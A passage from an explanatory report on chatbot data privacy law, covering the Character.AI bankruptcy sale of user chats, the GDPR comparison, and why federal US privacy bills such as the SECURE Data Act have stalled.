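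On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). That is about $1.50 per US account for the whole business. Disney won its separate licence for $20 million. The buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18 or the associated data, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The judge is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, and the company hopes to complete them around 31 December.

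The exclusion of minors is the states' clearest gain, but it depends on the company knowing a user's age, so the chats of a 15-year-old who signed up as an adult may still go to the buyer. The announcement doesn't explain what will happen to the excluded accounts. The sale still includes the AI models, along with whatever they learned from minors' chats.

#### Two readings of the privacy policy

The company argues that the transfer is allowed because its policy lets it disclose users' data if the business is sold. It also denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. Smirks and Pangs will keep the service running, and existing users will keep their characters and chat histories.

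The states also rely on the policy's statement that "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*). They argue that taking $32 million for a business that includes the chats breaks that promise.

The company has the better argument about the wording, because a clause written for the sale of a business usually prevails over a general statement. Most state privacy laws also don't treat the transfer of data along with a business as a sale. The exception in California's CCPA expressly mentions bankruptcy.

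The states have a better argument about what users were led to expect. Few people who told a chatbot "therapist" about self-harm would have read the clause on business transfers, and the Trustee's filing quoted a chatbot promising to share nothing without the user's explicit permission. If the policy did not mention a sale until July 2026, the company would also be applying a new rule to chats it had collected under the old one, which the FTC has opposed since the Gateway case. Section 363(b)(1) doesn't address this, because it covers only the policy in force on the day of the bankruptcy filing.

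#### What the contract requires on deletion requests

The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November contains no duty to honour deletion requests. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, describes its main terms for users:

- The company makes statements about users' consent, age checks and its dealings with state attorneys general, but these expire when the sale closes.
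- The buyer makes no commitment on privacy or safety for the period afterwards.
- The court order must let the chats move without anyone's further consent, and must free the buyer from liability for "any user interactions" before the closing.
- The order must not impose obligations that the buyer hasn't accepted.

These terms date from the $10 million bid, and the parties may have changed terms other than the exclusion of minors. In its December announcement, the company describes the buyer as committed to high privacy standards but mentions no duty to delete.

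According to the states, whoever buys the data under these terms need not comply with users' requests to delete it. Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, went further and called bankruptcy a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge", as quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*. Both statements describe the contract more accurately than the law. If the judge follows the 23andMe ruling, state privacy laws will apply to the buyer as they do to any other company. A user in Los Angeles could then send Smirks and Pangs a deletion request under the CCPA, though the buyer might reply that it had not collected the chats "from the consumer". Since 2025, California has also required buyers to respect opt-outs that people gave the previous owner. Washington State's health-data law would give users the right to have the buyer delete chats about their health.

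The user in Atlanta, whose attorney general joined the states' objection, has no such law to rely on. Their best protection would be a condition in the court order, which the judge could add. But the buyer could then argue that the order breached the contract and withdraw. Immersive Holdings, the backup bidder, could step in, but a lower price would leave less for creditors, who may include some of the families suing the company over harm to their children.

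An order that shields the buyer may also limit what regulators can do years later. According to White and Williams' *Bankruptcy Court Orders Texas to Strike Allegations In State Data Privacy Suit*, General Motors used the 2009 order from its bankruptcy to have allegations removed from a privacy suit that Texas brought about 15 years later. Such an order doesn't excuse what the buyer itself does with the data.

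Character.AI users can delete their accounts before the sale closes, as the company reminded them when it filed. That is the safest option for someone in Atlanta, although the company may have to keep some deleted chats as evidence in the lawsuits against it.

### The same sale under the GDPR

If a Berlin company with the same chats went bankrupt and a buyer acquired its shares, the controller would stay the same and the GDPR would not require a new legal basis, much as in the 23andMe deal. A buyer who wants to avoid the company's debts usually buys its assets instead and becomes a new controller. The insolvency administrator, who runs the company for its creditors, would then need a legal basis for handing over the chats, and the buyer would need one for keeping them.

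German data protection authorities issued guidance on such sales in 2024. A company can pass on ordinary customer data on the basis of a legitimate interest if customers learn of the sale in advance and have time to object, for example six weeks. If a user agrees to let the buyer take over the contract, the contract can justify passing on the chat history. Passing on sensitive data requires the person's explicit consent. Conversations with a chatbot "therapist" are full of details about health and sex lives, and software can't reliably separate them from the rest. So in practice, the buyer would have to ask all the users for consent and take only the chats of those who agreed.

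| | Character.AI's US chats | Chats in an EU company's assets |
|---|---|---|
| What the buyer needs | The bankruptcy judge's approval | A legal basis, and explicit consent for sensitive chats |
| Notice | A notice of the sale, approved by the court | Details of the buyer, its purposes and the source of the data, within a month |
| Objection | In writing to the court in Delaware, by a deadline | To the seller before the transfer, or to the buyer afterwards |
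| Deletion | Where state law provides for it | A right for every user, with exceptions |
| Earlier deletion requests | No duty in the November contract | The seller must tell the buyer about data it has erased |

The US notice was of little use to ordinary users. The company published it on its blog on 5 November as *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and objections were due 13 days later. Objections had to be in writing, follow the bankruptcy rules and reach the court clerk in Wilmington.

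A European buyer also couldn't rely on a court order to replace users' consent, because the GDPR takes precedence over national insolvency law. Regulators and judges enforced similar rules before the GDPR. In 2013 France's highest court declared the sale of a customer file void because the seller had not registered the file with the data protection authority, as French law then required. In 2015 Bavaria's data protection authority fined both the buyer and the seller of an online shop for transferring customers' email addresses without asking the customers or letting them object.

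The GDPR matters to the real sale too, because Character.AI has users in Europe. A judge in Delaware can protect Smirks and Pangs from claims in US courts, but his order is not a legal basis for processing personal data under EU law. Italy's regulator fined the company in July and could investigate the new owner, but it might struggle to collect a fine from a US company with no European assets.

#### What European courts have not settled

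Most insolvency law in the EU is national, and courts have said little about how it fits with the GDPR. They have not settled who is the controller, the party legally responsible for the data, while a company is being wound up. In 2013 the High Court in London, which then applied EU data protection law, held that the liquidators of a loan company were not the controllers of its old customer records. But in a 2024 opinion on a Polish case, an Advocate General, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, concluded that a court bailiff would be a controller when selling databases of an online platform's users to pay a debt. The Advocate General thought the GDPR could allow such a sale without the users' consent if it was necessary and proportionate. The opinion was not binding and did not concern insolvency, but an administrator could use the same argument to justify selling chats to pay creditors.

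The law is also unsettled when nobody buys the company. A hospital in the German town of Büren closed after its operator became insolvent, and patients' files lay in the abandoned building for about ten years. In 2020 Hamburg's higher administrative court held that the building's owner was not responsible for the files under the GDPR, because leaving them where they were did not count as processing. Chats on a rented server differ because someone has to keep the server running. But if the company no longer exists, a user who wants a chat erased may have nobody to ask except the hosting firm.

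The American procedure also has an advantage in timing. Character Technologies expects to complete the sale 80 days after filing for bankruptcy. By the end of November the judge had ordered the appointment of an ombudsman, and the company had disclosed who was backing its buyer after the ombudsman and the US Trustee objected to the bidder. EU law doesn't require a privacy ombudsman in insolvency cases. A European regulator can warn the administrator or ban a transfer, but only if it hears of the sale in time. A European user who complained after the sale closed would have a stronger legal claim against the buyer than an American would, but might wait years for a decision.

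## Why Congress has not passed a general privacy law

Since 2022, members of Congress have drafted three major bills that would have given people in every state a right to have their chats deleted. None has reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

### Constitutional starting points

EU lawmakers have a constitutional duty to protect personal data. Article 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, binding since 2009, gives everyone a right to protection of their personal data. Anyone who uses the data needs consent or another legal basis, people can see and correct their data, and an independent authority must check compliance. Article 8 does not mention erasure, and the right to it comes from ordinary legislation. A separate treaty article requires the Parliament and the Council to make rules on data protection. They can loosen the GDPR, as the Digital Omnibus would, but could not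 repeal it without replacing it. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice relied partly on Article 8 when it annulled a directive that required phone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' communications for six months to two years.

The US Constitution doesn't mention data protection, and its guarantees mostly bind the government. The Fourth Amendment limits how the police can obtain a chat, but not how long OpenAI can store it. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution generally does not require the state to protect people from one another. Congress may regulate companies' use of personal data under its power over interstate commerce, but nobody can sue to make it do so. California's constitution is unusual because its right to privacy also binds companies, which helped the plaintiffs in *Rodriguez v. Google*.

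Congress considered rules for companies in 1974, after the Watergate scandal. Senator Sam Ervin's original bill covered private databases as well as the government's and would have created a federal privacy board. The Privacy Act that Congress passed that December created no such board and covers federal agencies. An agency may keep only information about a person that is relevant and necessary to a purpose set by statute or presidential order, a rule much like one in the GDPR. Congress set up a commission to study rules for companies, and in 1977 it recommended separate rules for different industries, an approach the sectoral statutes largely follow. Some lawmakers still concentrate on the government. On 3 December 2026 Rep. April McClain Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, introduced the Federal Data Stewardship Act to hold the administration accountable for its handling of Americans' data, according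 to her office's *Representative April McClain Delaney Introduces Bill to Strengthen Privacy Protections* (2026).

### Three bills with a deletion right

| | American Data Privacy and Protection Act (2022) | American Privacy Rights Act (2024) | SECURE Data Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion right | Yes; companies must also tell third parties that received the data | Yes, with the same duty | Yes, but with an exception for product research and no duty to tell third parties |
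| Private suits | Limited, starting two years after the law takes effect | Limited, available at once | None |
| State laws | Overrides most privacy laws, with a long list of exceptions | Overrides most privacy laws, with fewer exceptions | Overrides any law that "relates to" the Act |
| Outcome | Passed a House committee 53–2; no floor vote | Committee vote cancelled | In committee in December 2026 |

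The disputes that stopped these bills were mostly about private lawsuits and preemption, meaning federal law overriding state law. The deletion right drew much less opposition. *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours the newest bill, lists the right among the features that all three bills share.

#### The bills of 2022 and 2024

The 2022 bill came closest to passing because each party gave something up. Democrats accepted that a federal law would override most state privacy laws, and Republicans accepted some private suits. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022) notes that these two issues had impeded earlier attempts. In committee, members shortened the waiting period for private suits from four years to two, according to WilmerHale's *Federal Privacy Proposal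 Advances Through House Committee* (2022).

The two committee members who voted against the bill were both California Democrats. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also a California Democrat, then declined to schedule a floor vote because she thought the bill would weaken her state's privacy law. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the responsible committee, objected that the bill gave individuals too weak a right to sue. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2023.

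In 2024 Cantwell drafted a new bill with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who by then chaired the House committee. The bill would have let people sue immediately (Congressional Research Service, 2024), which answered Cantwell's objection, but House Republican leaders disliked letting people sue. Civil rights groups also withdrew their support after a June draft dropped the bill's rules against discrimination. McMorris Rodgers cancelled the committee vote shortly before it was due to start on 27 June.

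#### The SECURE Data Act

No major general bill followed in 2025, though members proposed narrower ones. The *US Federal Privacy Legislation Tracker* lists, for example, a ban on DNA testing companies selling genetic data to China. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who now chairs the House committee, set up a working group in February 2025, and John Joyce, another Republican, introduced its bill in April 2026. In *SECURE Data Act* (2026), Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, two analysts at the privacy professionals' association IAPP, called the text an "opening salvo" and expected negotiations to change it considerably.

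The U.S. House of Representatives' *SECURE Data Act* (2026) would help the user in Atlanta. A company would have 45 days, plus another 45 if necessary, to delete data "provided by or obtained about" a consumer or explain its refusal. The user could appeal to the company and then complain to the FTC or Georgia's attorney general. A company could not use its terms of service to take these rights away.

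But the right has large gaps for chatbot users. Like Connecticut's law, the bill has an exception for internal product research, which could cover training on chats. If a company obtained data about a person from someone else, it could stop most uses of the data instead of deleting it. OpenAI could therefore keep the name of the colleague in the complaint to HR. A company could also charge for a third deletion request in the same year, or refuse it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Contextualizing the Proposed SECURE Data Act in the State Privacy Landscape* explains that consumer rights would not cover pseudonymous data if the company kept the identifying details separately.

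The bill would also repeal the Video Privacy Protection Act and stop the Communications Act from governing how companies handle personal data. The second change would apparently end cable companies' duty to destroy old customer records, the rule at issue in *Braitberg*. The Video Privacy Protection Act and the cable rule are two of the few federal limits on how long a business can keep adults' data.

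All 11 sponsors of HB 8413 are Republicans. *US HB8413* (LegiScan, 2026) lists no action after the bill's April referral to committee, although a subcommittee held a hearing on 3 June. *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) quotes Zweifel-Keegan calling the chance of a general law by the end of the year "vanishingly small". As far as is publicly known, the committee had not voted by early December. The bill will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

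Congress has found more agreement on narrower bills. In June 2026 leading House members from both parties agreed on changes to a children's internet safety bill, including provisions on privacy and data brokers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026). Congress is also considering stronger rights over financial data, according to PYMNTS's *Congress Considers Overhaul of Federal Financial Privacy Law, But There’s a Catch* (2026). Neither proposal would set general rules for adults' conversations with chatbots.

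### Preemption and California's fear of losing its law

The wording of a preemption clause can determine which state laws survive. The Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and Privacy Law* (2025) explains that courts read "covered by", the phrase in the 2022 and 2024 bills, fairly narrowly, so a federal law covers a subject only if it substantially takes it over. The Supreme Court has called "related to" clauses "deliberately expansive", although they may not preempt state laws only remotely connected to the federal one.

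Quinlan lists Washington's My Health My Data Act among the laws that the 2024 bill would have overridden, but that bill expressly preserved health privacy laws, so much of the act might have survived. The SECURE Data Act has no such exception. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks it could displace Washington's act, the general state privacy laws and California's system for deleting data held by brokers. Someone would still have to challenge each state law in court. Part of the CCPA might survive because it also covers employees' data, which the SECURE Data Act does not.

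The wording could also affect suits that don't rely on a privacy statute. *The SECURE Data Act*, by the New York law firm Paul, Weiss, warns that the clause could reach duties that judges have developed through case law. The firm was discussing data breaches, but a company could make the same argument against a claim for intrusion upon seclusion like the one in *Rodriguez*. If that argument succeeded, Americans could lose one of the few legal grounds on which a jury has punished a broken privacy promise.

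Business groups support strong preemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act* argues that differing state laws confuse consumers and impose significant costs on companies. At the June hearing, the head of Kentucky's chamber of commerce said that small firms struggled with the differences between state laws. Guthrie argued for preemption on technological grounds, saying, "We're not competing with Europe to regulate. We're competing with China to innovate," according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026).

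California objects that a single national rule would probably be weaker than its own. Its voters strengthened the CCPA in a 2020 referendum, and its 52 House members are the largest state delegation. The state's privacy agency told Congress in April that the SECURE Data Act would not limit data retention and would cap free requests, according to Security Boulevard's *Hey Rocky, Watch Me Pull a Rabbit Out of My Hat* (2026). The agency would also lose its role in enforcement, because the bill leaves enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general. Californians would gain little from the bill, because their state has already enacted a broader deletion right, which extends to data collected from other people.

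Many Democrats want a federal minimum that states can exceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP*. HIPAA is a good precedent, since it overrides conflicting state rules but keeps those that protect patients better. But companies would gain little from a federal minimum because they would have to follow both the new law and the state laws. This makes the dispute hard to settle by compromising on the rights themselves.

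The complaint about the cost of complying with different state laws is stronger for small firms than for chatbot companies. OpenAI already runs one deletion procedure that accepts requests from anyone. The American Action Forum's *Securing Comprehensive Privacy* complains that businesses must spend their effort on "minor differences" between state laws. But if the differences are minor, a company can follow the strictest law everywhere, though some customers would then get more than their state requires.

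Congress has also been reluctant to override state laws on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year limit on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

### Private suits and the fear of class actions

Companies worry most about laws that let people claim fixed sums without proving a loss. Their main example is the Biometric Information Privacy Act, a 2008 Illinois law on fingerprints and face scans. It allows $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Facebook settled a case under the act for $650 million. In 2023 Illinois's highest court held that each scan without valid consent was a separate violation, and the restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it might owe its workers more than $17 billion. The state changed the law the next year to limit each worker to one recovery. If a federal law set fixed damages for each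 chat a company failed to delete, a chatbot company with millions of users could face similar sums.

ITIF argues that private suits would encourage baseless claims and discourage companies from offering new products. Its *State Privacy Laws Show the SECURE Data Act's Merits and Political Appeal* (2026) defends the bill as reflecting what Republican and Democratic states have already chosen. No general state privacy law lets people sue over an ignored deletion request, which supports that argument. EFF objects that people could not protect their own rights under the bill. The lack of FTC privacy cases against large chatbot companies supports this objection.

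The bill would also make official enforcement slower than in California. Neither the FTC nor a state could act until 45 days after notifying the company, and the company could escape liability by fixing the problem in that time. This might work quite well for a user with one undeleted chat, because the company's easiest fix would be to delete it. But it would do little to deter a company from ignoring other users' deletion requests until an official notified it.

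At the hearing, Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center made a broader criticism. She argued in *Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald* (2026) that rights to see and delete data leave the work to individuals, and that a good law must put duties on companies. A user who doesn't know that a de-identified copy exists will not ask the company to delete it, even if they could sue.

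A privacy law can let people sue without entitling them to a fixed sum per violation. The 2022 bill took this approach, letting people recover their actual losses and ask for a court order. This would have removed much of the incentive for huge class actions, but also much of the benefit of suing for someone who had lost no money. The suits would also have gone to federal court, where a person must show a concrete injury. A user whose only complaint was an undeleted chat might therefore have failed in court even if this bill, the most successful so far, had become law.

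### The First Amendment argument

Some companies and scholars argue that limits on using data restrict speech. Their strongest precedent is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Pharmacies sold firms such as IMS Health records of which drugs each doctor prescribed. The firms removed patients' names and sold reports to drug makers, whose sales representatives used them to decide which doctors to visit and what to say. Vermont barred pharmacies from selling the records for marketing, and drug makers from using them for marketing, unless the doctor consented. Researchers and others could still use the records.

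The Supreme Court struck down Vermont's law six to three. The majority reasoned that creating and sharing information is speech, and that Vermont had singled out one message and one group of speakers. The dissenters considered the law an ordinary regulation of commerce. A chatbot company could use the majority's reasoning to argue that it trains on chats to produce text, so a ban on training would restrict its speech. A law that forbade training on chats but allowed market research with them would be especially vulnerable to this challenge, because it would resemble Vermont's.

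A duty to delete a customer's own data on request is different. It applies whatever the company wants to say and to whom, and it comes into force only when the customer asks. The majority itself suggested that Vermont might have had a better case with a broader privacy rule that allowed disclosure in only a few situations, as HIPAA does. Two older rulings also help:

- In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), the Court upheld a law that let people who had received advertising they considered erotic make the sender delete their names from its mailing lists.
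- In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Court held that the First Amendment did not protect two newspapers from a claim that they had broken a promise to keep a source's name secret. A law that enforces promises in general can therefore apply to a company's promise to delete chats.

The reply is less convincing when the request comes from the colleague. Removing the colleague's name from the user's saved complaint would alter what the user wrote, so the user would have a free speech interest too. A court might accept a duty to remove the name from training data but not from the user's chat history.

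The free speech argument has influenced how bills are written more than it has blocked them. The SECURE Data Act states that its requirements may not adversely affect free speech, which would give companies another defence against deletion requests. As far as is publicly known, no court has struck down the deletion right in a general state privacy law.

### The economic case for the American approach

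Defenders of the American approach argue that it costs businesses less, lets providers compete on privacy and directs enforcement at real harm. The point about cost needs separating from the complaint about differing state laws. ITIF estimated in 2022 that fifty different state laws could cost the economy more than $1 trillion over ten years. That is an argument for a single federal law, and it assumes a law in every state, whereas fewer than half had one in 2026. The case against a European-style law rests mainly on studies of what happened after the GDPR took effect in 2018:

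- Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. They concluded that the GDPR led about a third of the apps to leave and cut the launch of new ones by half.
- Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked which outside technology firms some 27,000 websites used. Use fell by 15% for EU visitors soon after the GDPR took effect, and the market became more concentrated as websites kept Google and dropped smaller firms. Both effects had faded by the end of 2018.
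- Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) found that investors made fewer deals with young EU technology firms, compared with similar American ones.
- Demirer and colleagues (2024) used records from a cloud provider. Two years after the GDPR took effect, EU firms stored 26% less data than comparable American firms and did 15% less computing with it.

These results are good evidence that the GDPR did economic harm, much of it to small firms. They are weaker evidence about chatbots, since all of them concern the period before ChatGPT and most measure advertising, apps or investment. They also don't measure most of the benefits the law was meant to bring. An app that vanished because it collected too much data counts as a loss in the first study, although some users were better off without it. The 26% fall in storage is a loss to firms that would have used the data, but it benefits people who don't want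 companies to keep their old health questions, as the law intended.

Light privacy rules are only one possible reason the United States has most of the leading chatbot companies. It also has far more venture capital than the EU and the largest cloud providers. The same American companies sell their chatbots in Europe under the GDPR, and Italy's ban on ChatGPT lasted only a month.

Competition does not reliably protect consumers, as Anthropic's move to training by default showed. But the concentration that Johnson and colleagues found is a reason for concern, because a small chatbot company has fewer lawyers than Google to document its legal bases. A federal law could reduce this problem by exempting small firms, as the SECURE Data Act does for most companies with fewer than 200,000 consumers or less than $25 million in yearly revenue. The GDPR has no general exemption for small firms.

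Targeted enforcement can be severe without Congress writing rules for everyone, as the Everalbum order showed. But it does little for users whose chatbot company never promised to delete anything.

The GDPR's rules on legal bases, consent and assessments probably account for much more of its cost than deletion does. More than 20 states have already enacted a deletion right, and the large chatbot companies have built the forms and schedules to honour it, so extending that right to Georgia would cost them little. A duty to justify every stored copy would cost them more but would also do more for users there.
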